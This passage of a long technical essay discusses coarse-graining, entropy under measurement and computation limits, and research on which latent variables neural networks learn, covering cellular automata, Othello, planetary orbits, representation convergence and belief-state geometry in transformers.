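At that rate, predicting the atoms one millisecond ahead would require about 3.3 × 10^26 additional bits of initial measurement, or 13 million per atom. Quantum mechanics rules out such precision. Nobody could simulate that many atoms either, but a computer fast enough to do so would still lack the necessary measurements, so the summary is due to a measurement limit.

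Repeatedly measuring the gas would be impractical. One snapshot would fill more than 80 exabytes of memory, and the observer would have to replace half of it every nanosecond. By Landauer's principle, which Ebtekar and Hutter derive in an algorithmic form, erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Erasing outdated measurements of this cubic centimetre of gas would therefore take about a gigawatt.

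The gas's total energy is much easier to predict. If the argon is in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, its internal energy fluctuates slightly. Shalizi and Moore calculate that the energy carries 33.3 bits, of which 4.4 are new each millisecond. The other 28.9 bits, or 87%, help predict the next value.

These figures also show how close the energy comes to being a natural latent over its own past and future readings. Shalizi and Moore treat the energy as Markovian, meaning that once its present value is known, earlier values don't help predict later ones, so mediation holds exactly. The past record includes the present reading and therefore determines it. Future readings leave 33.3 − 28.9 = 4.4 bits of uncertainty about the present reading, which is the redundancy error.

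Shalizi and Moore define macrostates in general by this Markov property. An observer starts with whatever they can measure and groups together all histories that give the same probabilities for future measurements. These groups are the coarsest description that predicts those measurements as well as the full history does. The choice of what to measure is subjective, but the dynamics then determine the groups.

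This definition limits what the observer can measure but not what they can compute. An observer with unlimited time who watches the output of a pseudorandom generator will eventually recover the seed, so the seed is part of the macrostate, even though an observer with limited computing time can't tell the output from coin flips.

The same thing can't happen with a thermometer in a gas. Even if the readings gave 33 bits per millisecond, chaos would make about 3.3 × 10^26 bits of new microscopic detail relevant in the same time, so no amount of computing could reconstruct the state of the atoms from the readings.

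Suppose a program simulates a gas by moving particles around a grid with reversible integer arithmetic, from a simple starting arrangement. The simulated gas may have the same temperature and pressure as a real one, and these measurements may be just as useful to an observer with little time. But a computer with access to the full memory could run the program backwards and recover the starting arrangement. Temperature in the simulation is therefore due to a limit on computation, although the physics looks the same.

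For real gases, the argument from measurement still lacks a proof. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that some coarse-graining is Markovian, and they say it is an open question when this holds in general. The rigorous examples are artificial systems such as the multibaker map. Their results are also classical, and they consider it an open problem to extend them to quantum information.

### Can a computing limit explain heat?

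The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* starts with simple rules that turn an orderly state into an apparently random pattern. Anyone who knows the rules and the starting state can recompute the pattern, but no known method finds regularities in the pattern alone. On this view, entropy increases because observers can't undo the computation.

Aaronson considers both explanations. The entropy of a mixing system increases at the expected rate if the dynamics are random, or if entropy is defined as the length of the shortest *fast* program that outputs the state. In a reply to the physicist Sean Carroll, he wrote that his limit on computation serves the same purpose as coarse-graining in physics.

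Ebtekar and Hutter have an argument against using any computable quantity as the entropy in the second law, and it applies to time-bounded complexity. Suppose a short program runs for a long time on a reversible computer and prints a string x with high time-bounded complexity. The computer can then remove x in three steps:

1. Run the program again to make a second copy of x, keeping a record of the computation.
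2. Use the second copy to erase the first reversibly.
3. Run the program backwards, which removes the second copy and the record.

The memory is now as simple as it was before the program first ran. Time-bounded complexity rose and then fell by the same large amount, with no compensating increase elsewhere, so it can't obey a second law. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity was low throughout.

Real gases don't unmix like this, which is evidence that their irreversibility isn't only due to how slowly observers compute. Shalizi and Moore object similarly to the idea that entropy is just ignorance, since it would imply that "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". Their objection applies equally to the idea that entropy is just a result of limited computation.

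A computing limit can still have physical consequences. An agent that can't rewind the computation has no use for x and may dump it into its surroundings. According to Ebtekar and Hutter, this is when entropy is really produced, because the program can no longer access the discarded bits. In *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, Aaronson lists as an open problem whether structure defined by coarse-graining is related to structure defined by limits on computing.

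### Cream in coffee, fluids and solid objects

When someone pours cream into coffee, tendrils form and then disappear. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) tried to measure this structure in a simulation. They filled the top half of a grid with cream and the bottom half with coffee, and repeatedly swapped a random pair of unlike neighbours. As the grid mixed, they blurred images of it and compressed them with gzip. The file size rose and later fell, as they had expected.

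The rise was probably an artefact of rounding, which can push cells on the border between two shades of grey into either shade. Aaronson reported in a blog post with the same title that Brent Werness, a probability theorist, had found a serious error days after the paper appeared. A known theorem implies that the blurred image stays simple throughout.

The paper already contained a proof for a version in which the cream particles move independently. Chance fluctuations average out over large enough squares, so the grid size and elapsed time are enough to calculate the shade of each row. For a 100 × 100 grid after 10,000 steps, these two numbers take about 20 bits. This summary is due to a measurement limit. Every step adds fresh randomness, so an observer who sees only the blurred image can't compute where the individual particles are.

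Tendrils in a real cup are harder to classify. Aaronson and colleagues point out that sophistication stays small for mixing liquids, as it does for nearly all samples from a simple process, so the shape of a particular tendril counts as noise. They suggest that a version of sophistication that limits computation might count the tendrils as structure.

Fluid flow involves both missing information and missing computation. Engineers describe a fluid by its density and velocity at each point because they can't measure its molecules, and faster computers won't change that. They may also replace a well-measured pattern of eddies with a single number for the average drag on a wing. With more computing, they could simulate the eddies themselves, until chaos in the flow amplified small measurement errors enough to make the simulation inaccurate.

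Six numbers give the position and orientation of a solid object such as a cup. An observer with a faster computer would still describe the cup by these numbers, because no amount of computing could recover the vibrations of its atoms from a glance. In the Game of Life, by contrast, every cell is visible, and an observer summarizes the cells as moving objects because of limited computing power.

Engineers design computers to protect some of their physical details from chaos. Ebtekar and Hutter note that because memory is built to be stable, one must treat each of its states separately, even when the temperature and pressure are identical. The bits therefore summarise the electronics because of a limit on measurement, while a description such as "this program plays chess" summarises the bits because of a limit on computation. Someone with a copy of the memory and enough time could work out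 every move without relying on that description.

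## What networks learn from data made by simple rules

A researcher who trains a neural network on data from a known rule can check whether the network learned the rule or a shortcut. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on data from cellular automata, chaotic equations and chess games, and reported the results as epiplexity, the length of a time-limited observer's best model. Other researchers trained networks on board games and planetary orbits and tested which variables the networks relied on, something that can't be determined from a model's length.

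### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They measure the information in a network by how many bits it takes to describe the training that produced its weights. Counting the weights would overstate this information, since a network with a billion weights may have trained on only a few examples.

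In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's current probabilities, and both sides then train their copies on that token. They repeat this for every token, so the receiver ends up with both the data and the trained network. The total message length is the area under the training-loss curve.

Finzi and colleagues estimate the network's share of the message by subtracting the bits it would take to encode the same data with the final network. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 3 bits per token to 1 over the first million tokens and stays at 1 for the next nine million. The message takes 11 million bits, and encoding the data with the final network would take 10 million, so the estimate for the network is 1 million bits.

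The subtraction relies on symmetry of information, in the form

K(network) = K(data, network) − K(data | network).

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this is not rigorous. First, the measured lengths are only upper bounds on the two complexities, so the difference between the lengths need not bound the difference between the complexities. Second, symmetry of information guarantees only that a short program for the network exists. That program may take too long to run, and symmetry of information itself can fail under a time limit.

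Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues describe in full, avoids the subtraction by training a second network, the student, on data that it generates itself:

1. The student generates a numbered list of possible training batches from a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
2. A teacher network, usually one that is training on the real data, accepts one batch. The acceptance rule gives the accepted batches the same distribution as the teacher's own samples.
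3. The sender transmits the number of the accepted batch, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

Each number takes about D_KL(teacher || student) bits, which is close to zero once the two networks' predictions match. In the example above, if the teacher's loss were 0.2 bits per token below the student's for the first million tokens and equal to it after that, the code would take about 200,000 bits.

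Sending a real network this way is usually impractical, because the sender may have to generate about 2^D_KL batches to find an acceptable one. But the receiver needs only about as much time as ordinary training takes, so the code describes a model with a known running time. Researchers who want only the code's length can skip the search and draw samples directly from the teacher.

Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates were typically several times larger than requential ones, but that both ranked similar data sets in much the same order. They also show that the prequential formula approximates requential coding with a fixed teacher that already matches the data. This supports the formula without relying on symmetry of information. It also explains the high estimates, because a teacher far ahead of its student takes more bits to encode.

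Both estimates still depend on the network and how it trains. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Their code also keeps counting information after the network has forgotten it. *Compositional Objectives* adds that neither method gives a signal that takes little compute to calculate at each batch and that a network could train on directly.

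### Three rules of eight bits each

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off. Each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible settings, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. For each rule, they tried networks with widths from 16 to 512 and one to nine layers, and estimated the two quantities for 100 million predicted cells.

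| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | low | low | soon reaches its minimum |
| 30 | its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is on | maximal | near zero | no progress |
| 54 | its own value, flipped if either neighbour is on | medium | high | falls slowly as computing increases |

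Rule 15 is easy because each step only moves the pattern one place to the right and flips every cell. On a ring of cells, 48 steps move the pattern 48 places, and the 48 flips cancel. The networks could not distinguish Rule 30's rows from coin flips. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and the networks kept learning more from them.

An observer with unlimited time needs the same short program for all three, with a different eight-bit rule in each case. The differences in the table therefore come from the observer's limits, but running time in the ordinary sense was not the limit. Simulating 48 steps takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. The largest network had about 28 million weights, by the usual formula for its width and depth, and performed several billion arithmetic operations to predict one row. A suitable program can even find the rule easily, by running all 256 elementary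 rules on a single example, which takes fewer than a million cell updates.

The networks had enough operations but could not arrange them in the right sequence. Each of the nine layers had to compute the equivalent of more than five steps of the rule, and the network had to learn how during training. Finzi and colleagues list their restriction to transformers as a source of error, but expect such errors to matter little in most cases. For rule 30 the difference is as large as it can be. The definition of time-bounded entropy allows any program within the time limit, including a direct simulation, which would leave almost no entropy. The measured values for rules 30 and 54 therefore apply to observers that learn the way these networks do.

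### Running a rule backwards

Finzi and colleagues also tested whether one direction of a calculation is harder for networks to learn than the other. They ran rule 30 for eight steps and trained networks to predict the last row from the first, or the first from the last. The loss reached the theoretical minimum in the forward direction, but in the backward direction it stayed above the minimum for every row length they tried.

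Rule 30 was chosen as a conjectured one-way function, but eight steps of it are easy to undo when every cell is visible. Given a guess for the old values of two adjacent cells, the new value of the left one determines the old value of the cell to its left, and repeating this around the ring gives the whole old row. There are four possible guesses, so a row has at most four predecessors, and going back eight steps gives at most 4^8 = 65,536 candidates. For a row of 32 cells, a laptop could find them all in a fraction of a second.

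The backward gap therefore shows that trained networks can fail to find an inverse that is both short and fast. It is not evidence that rule 30 is one-way. The networks probably do worse backward because inverting the rule takes more sequential work than running it forward. After eight forward steps, each cell depends on only 17 starting cells, and all cells can update in parallel. The inverse goes around the ring one cell at a time and repeats this for each step, which is a poor fit for a network with few layers.

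In another experiment, the networks had to infer something that the program that generated the data never inferred. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, deleted the first h bits of the starting row, and trained a three-layer network to predict the final row from the remaining bits. For every h from 0 to 5, the total loss for the final row fell to h bits, the minimum, because the rest of that row is predictable once its early cells have revealed the hidden bits.

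The computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network runs all 2^h possibilities through the rule and drops those that disagree with the cells seen so far. Five hidden bits leave only 32 possibilities, but at the same rate of growth, a 128-bit seed would require far more computing than is feasible.

The hidden bits are latents, and in this case the loss is evidence about them, because a network can reach the minimum only if its predictions change with the visible cells as those of someone inferring the hidden bits would. The estimated epiplexity also rose with h, although deleting bits adds almost nothing to the program that generates the data.

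A second version hides a latent that is easier to infer. A program produces a sequence of 512 symbols using a random table, which gives the probability that each of eight symbols follows each other symbol. The network receives the sequence and part of the table. When Finzi and colleagues hid the probabilities for some symbols, the network first learned to look up the visible ones and later to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. Its loss reached the value expected if it did both. Epiplexity was highest when the table was partly hidden, because the network then needed both methods.

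The hidden probabilities resemble the bias of a die. They can be estimated from any long enough stretch of the sequence, and they account for what separate stretches have in common. This is the best evidence in the paper that a network learns to recover an approximately natural latent, even though it is trained only to predict the next symbol.

### When more computing removes structure

Finzi and colleagues usually expect epiplexity to rise with computing, since a larger budget lets a network learn more, but they found an exception in Rule 54. They compared two ways of predicting a row 64 steps ahead. The direct network predicts that row at once. The looped network first writes out every fourth row on the way and uses each to predict the next. The researchers counted the extra rows in both the running time and the description length.

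At small compute budgets, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the looped network gave the shorter description, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the direct network had probably been learning more and more types of moving pattern, while the looped one learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly.

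Writing out every eighth row gave no advantage over direct prediction, possibly because each cell then depends on too many earlier cells. The value of a cell four steps ahead depends on nine cells, which have 512 possible settings, but eight steps ahead it depends on 17 cells, which have 131,072. The jumps between written rows may have to be short before they are easier to learn than the patterns.

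This is the closest experimental parallel to the choice between a 300-bit rule and a 20,000-bit table. It also shows why two agents might use different latents for the same data, if one tracks moving patterns and the other only updates cells. However, the researchers trained the looped network on the correct intermediate rows, and with additional computation alone, a network might never have learned the rule. The evidence for moving patterns is also indirect, since it comes from description lengths rather than from variables found inside the networks.

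In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues used the Lorenz equations, which describe a chaotic system with three variables whose path traces a butterfly shape. They gave a network the starting state, with 10 bits for each variable, and trained it to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times later. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each Lyapunov time, so over 30 it grows about 10^13-fold, which uses up 43 bits of precision. Knowing the starting state made almost no difference to the loss or the epiplexity. The network learned how often the system visits each region of the butterfly.

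The path is unpredictable because measurement is limited. Even a faster observer could not predict it from a starting state known only to 10 bits per variable. The butterfly, however, follows from the equations. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with enough computing power could derive it from them, while one with very little has to learn it as extra structure, which may take more bits than the equations do. In that respect the butterfly is like the moving patterns of rule 54.

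### Board positions in chess and Othello

Finzi and colleagues trained networks with 1 million to 160 million weights on records of online chess games, each written in one of two orders. In the first, the moves come before the final board, so a network can predict the board by following the moves. In the second, the final board comes first, so the network has to predict moves that could lead to it, which is harder.

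With enough compute, the board-first order produced higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. At small compute budgets the two orders did not differ, perhaps because the networks had learned only surface regularities that both orders share. The total information in a game is the same in either order, so the gap is another effect of the observer's limits.

The researchers then trained 10-million-weight versions on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two versions were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly better at sorting positions into nine categories by which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that predicting moves from a board forces a network to represent positions in more detail.

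A simpler possible explanation is that the board-first network had an advantage on the judging task because that task begins with a written board, and only this network had learned to start from one. It had no advantage on the puzzles, which begin with moves. To separate the two explanations, one could give both networks the same moves and test whether the board-first network's internal variables contain more information about the position.

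In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the board game Othello to test more directly which latent a network uses. They trained several types of network to predict moves, and nearly every top prediction was legal. They then gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled games, and looked at its labels for other games. A network that uses the board as its latent should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to games that reach different boards.

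On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, about the same as a network that had never trained on Othello. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the other network scored 0.84. The trained networks tended to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. When they learned to draw the board, they often misplaced pieces but still got the legal moves right.

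The set of legal moves is a smaller latent than the board, and it is enough for predicting a legal next move but not whole games, because two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different moves two turns later. A good predictor therefore needs information about the board, even if it does not rely on the board when it generalises from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues found signs of such information. When they trained the transformer to predict which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained network on the same task. So a network can contain information about a variable without relying on that variable when it generalises to a new task.

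### The direction of text

Ordinary text comes from no known rule, but we can still compare how well networks predict it forwards and backwards. By the chain rule for entropy, a text contains the same total information in either direction. Yet Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, found that large enough networks learn to predict the next token better than the previous one. The difference was small but consistent across languages, network sizes and training times. The researchers attribute it to sparsity and computational complexity.

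*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that networks learn text equally well forward and backward, because the lowest possible loss, the entropy rate of the text, is the same in both directions. The argument holds for an ideal predictor, but a real network doesn't reach that minimum and may end up further from it in one direction. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a text that contains two primes and their product. If the primes come first, the network can predict the product by multiplying, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes requires factoring it, which is much harder.

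Nobody has shown that ordinary text contains enough such calculations to explain the gap. The networks could also differ in loss without having different latents. For example, a forward network and a backward one might both track the topic of a text, even if one is slightly worse at predicting exact words.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated epiplexity for five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. They found the most structure in text, less in chess and the least in images, where over 99% of the information was random. They derived a formula for much larger data sets from published measurements of how loss falls with more training. For a trillion tokens and a very large network, it gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of structure for text and about 5 billion bits for images of 32 × 32 pixels. These figures use the less rigorous prequential estimate. They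 may help explain why training on text is so useful, but they do not show that two networks would store the same 11 gigabytes.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns something like the force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The transformer predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

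They then trained the network further on examples of the force on a planet, but its predictions for other points were poor. They used a program to search for a formula that fitted the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

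That control had an advantage. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but in these simulations the mass hardly affects the orbit, so no observer could infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal both masses. The search still found the wrong law, a force proportional to m1/e^r, so the missing mass does not explain the failure.

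*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, so it had to learn their order from data. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that the best linear fit from its representations of the symbols to the true coordinates had an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of positions, a network cannot reliably compute distances or the inverse-square force that depends on them.

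In a simpler test with sine waves, the researchers measured how the error in the learned map depends on the amount of data and the number of intervals. Doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map, according to their fitted formula. This limit comes from how they encoded the positions and has little to do with running time.

Liu and colleagues then used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that the network would learn to tolerate its own small errors. The latents it learned now depended on how much of the past it was given. It fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve when it had a long history, but represented the force when it had only the most recent positions.

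Newton's equation explains why a short history favours the force. If r(t) is a planet's position relative to the sun, GM is the strength of the sun's gravity and Δ is a short time step, then

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − Δ² × GM × r(t)/|r(t)|³.

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so predicting the third from them also requires the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given many positions can fit the curve without using the force.

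The two networks have the same data but different latents, so they compute different quantities on the way to their predictions. If the sun's mass is known, the complete Keplerian and Newtonian descriptions still carry the same information, and translation between them is efficient in both directions. A few lines of algebra convert a position and velocity into an ellipse and a place on it, and a few more convert them back.

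Kepler's description of an orbit fits the conditions for a natural latent better than Newton's does here. If the observables are two separate stretches of one orbit, the ellipse and the planet's timing along it can be worked out from either stretch and together determine both, so they satisfy redundancy and mediation. The force at a given moment does neither by itself, because it changes as the planet moves. Different orbits share Newton's inverse-square law, so it belongs in the part of a model that applies to every solar system.

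## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same latents

The two orbit networks learned different latents because researchers gave them histories of different lengths. Networks in general use also differ in size, architecture and training data, but Wentworth and Lorell argue that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations, citing a 2024 study as evidence. Later work is more mixed, and much of it measures something weaker than a shared latent.

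### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the real world.

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a point in space. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues gave both the same inputs, listed each input's nearest neighbours in each network's space, and measured what fraction of neighbours the two lists shared. A score of 1 means the lists always match. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, unrelated networks score about 0.01.

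Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision networks, and measured how often the two kinds of network placed the same items close together. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

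"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, while small ones may settle on different approximations. Networks also favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly. "Simple" here has to mean simple for that kind of network, so what counts as simple may depend on the architecture. It can't mean low Kolmogorov complexity, because a network can't use a 300-bit rule that takes 37 years to run.

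Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. The best such network gives each pair a similarity of

log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ),

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and either identifies the event, then these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions. Both networks therefore arrive at the same similarities.

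This argument does not limit how much computing a network can do. If someone encrypts every caption with the same key, each event still has exactly one caption, so the formula gives the same similarities. A real network could not work out those similarities for encrypted captions it had never seen. The argument therefore supports convergence only for observations that networks can feasibly learn from. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for one purpose may use more efficient shortcuts, and that this will matter more if energy or computing power limits further growth.

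### Corrections to the similarity scores

Another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks using the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size inflates such scores in two ways. Unrelated networks get a positive CKA score when their activations have many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, and in this setting there were up to eight per input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

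To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the highest score, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded, counted only the part of the real score above it, and rescaled that part so that a perfect score stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

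Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set, so those neighbours may be only loosely related to the input. When they searched 15 million captioned images instead, the overlap between a vision network's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large set, the vision network might match a picture of a car to pictures of cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to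 captions about the same make.

Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. Networks can therefore agree at this finer scale if they get the same kind of data. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer become more similar to vision networks as their reasoning scores improve.

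These studies have not settled the question. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the highest score over all layers can distort a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from each model's own features. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction, so convergence on distances remains possible. They also attributed at least part of the drop in neighbour overlap to the finer scale of the test. The finer scale explains why a larger set is more demanding, but not why image and text networks agree so much less on it than two networks of the same kind.

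Some similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so a high CKA score alone doesn't show that two networks share a latent.

### From similar geometry to efficient translation

Similarity scores can also miss a shared latent. Two natural latents over the same observables must carry the same information, but they can arrange it differently. Shi and colleagues note that stretching the distances between points without changing their order preserves every point's neighbours but can lower CKA. A more complicated rearrangement could also change the neighbours without losing any information.

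Two networks may place the same inputs near each other even though they track different features, because those features usually occur together, as snow and mountains do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores based on correlations can't determine what a representation is about, and calls for tests based on tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

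Model stitching is a stronger test. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer, usually a linear one, and check whether the combined network still works. Huh and colleagues describe successful stitching between two vision networks trained on different sets of images, and between a vision network and a language model, which together captioned pictures. When this works, the connecting layer efficiently translates the information that the task needs, though the networks may differ in everything else.

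*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that networks started from different random weights learn the same features up to a rotation, and that this rotation is fast to compute. But these networks have the same architecture and data, so the result doesn't show that networks with different computational limits would learn the same features.

### Belief states of a known process

None of these tests compares a network's latent with the best possible one. Researchers can make that comparison by generating the training data from a process simple enough that they can calculate the best latent exactly.

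A hidden Markov process has a hidden state that changes at random and emits a token at each step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens can calculate how probable each hidden state is. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*. If it is η and the next token is x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT^(x)),

where the matrix T^(x) gives the probability of each change of state together with the emission of x.

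The belief state mediates exactly between past and future tokens. The past tokens determine it, but the future tokens usually don't, so it fails the redundancy condition and is not, in general, a natural latent. For a minimal process, the belief state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as possible, much like a macrostate in Shalizi and Moore's sense.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict tokens from a process with three hidden states. The process's belief states are points in a triangle, and the ones that can occur form a fractal. They used a fifth of the data to fit a linear map from the network's activations to the belief states, and the map reproduced the fractal on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the belief states before fitting.

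This result alone doesn't show that the network learned belief states. In this process, a linear formula converts the belief state into the next-token probabilities and back, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal.

The second process gives better evidence. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities but different later ones. The distances between the network's representations matched those between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the next-token probabilities. The information was spread over several layers, none of which contained all of it. The network had therefore learned more than it needed to predict the next token, presumably because it would need the rest for later tokens.

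### What attention does to belief states

The formula for updating beliefs has to run one token at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, processes those tokens in parallel and adds up the results. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how small transformers handle this mismatch.

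They found that attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token, calculated as if no other token had appeared. An example calculated from this description shows the drawback. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. The process stays in the same state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. Each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.2.

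| Tokens seen | Probability of state A, correct | Probability of state A, separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 33% |
| A | 60% | 60% |
| A, A | 73% | 75% |
| a long run of As | 82% | 93% |

The separate corrections overstate the evidence because they ignore the fact that, after one A, another was already likely.

In the trained networks, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that matched this approximation for a middle range of settings. The next layer, which processes each position separately, then transformed the fractal into one close to the correct belief states. The same network thus contains an approximation that takes less computation at one stage and nearly the best latent at the next.

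The approximation can also fail. If the process is more likely to move to each of the other states than to stay where it is, a token's effect on the belief changes sign with each step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a network with one attention head (one set of such weights) represented the belief states incompletely and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed this.

Other small networks simplify more. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the correct belief has five possible values, but just after attention the network represents only three: positive, negative and undecided.

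Different architectures can also learn similar representations. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares transformers with Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. On a process with five hidden states, Mamba's last-layer activations formed one cluster for each state, in the same arrangement as in transformers.

### Latents that a probe can decode and latents that a network uses

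Shai and colleagues showed that a *probe*, a simple predictor trained on a network's activations, can decode the belief state. They did not test whether the network uses that state to update its beliefs. A powerful probe can decode almost anything the input determines, because it can do the calculation itself. Researchers therefore usually restrict probes to linear formulas, but linear probes can miss a latent that the network uses. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves their second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

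Testing whether a network uses a latent requires changing the latent inside the network and seeing whether the output changes as it should. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with six open language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each model a 20,000-token prompt from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, without training it on the processes. Linear probes decoded the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

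The models' predictions were less impressive. One model with nine billion weights was typically about as accurate as a predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens. Predictions read from the middle layers were often better than the model's actual output, so the models contained information about the belief state that they did not fully use.

Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief state with the encoding of a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implies, but inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is good evidence that the models use at least part of what the probes decode.

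It's not entirely clear which part of the encoded belief state the network uses. The next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so changing the encoded belief also changes the encoding of those probabilities. Changes that left these probabilities the same still affected later layers, but Balcells and colleagues could not determine whether they influenced predictions beyond the next token. Probes also scored surprisingly well on tokens that followed no pattern or depended only on the previous token, so part of the high R² does not come from tracking beliefs.

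*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites a similar warning that networks can pass standard tests for a world model while their internal state is incoherent. The Othello transformer also contained information it did not fully use.

### Two algorithms for the same sum

Networks can also learn the same function using different intermediate latents. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, where numbers wrap around after 58 as hours do on a clock. The networks typically placed the numbers on several circles, each with a different spacing, then combined the two inputs in one of two ways.

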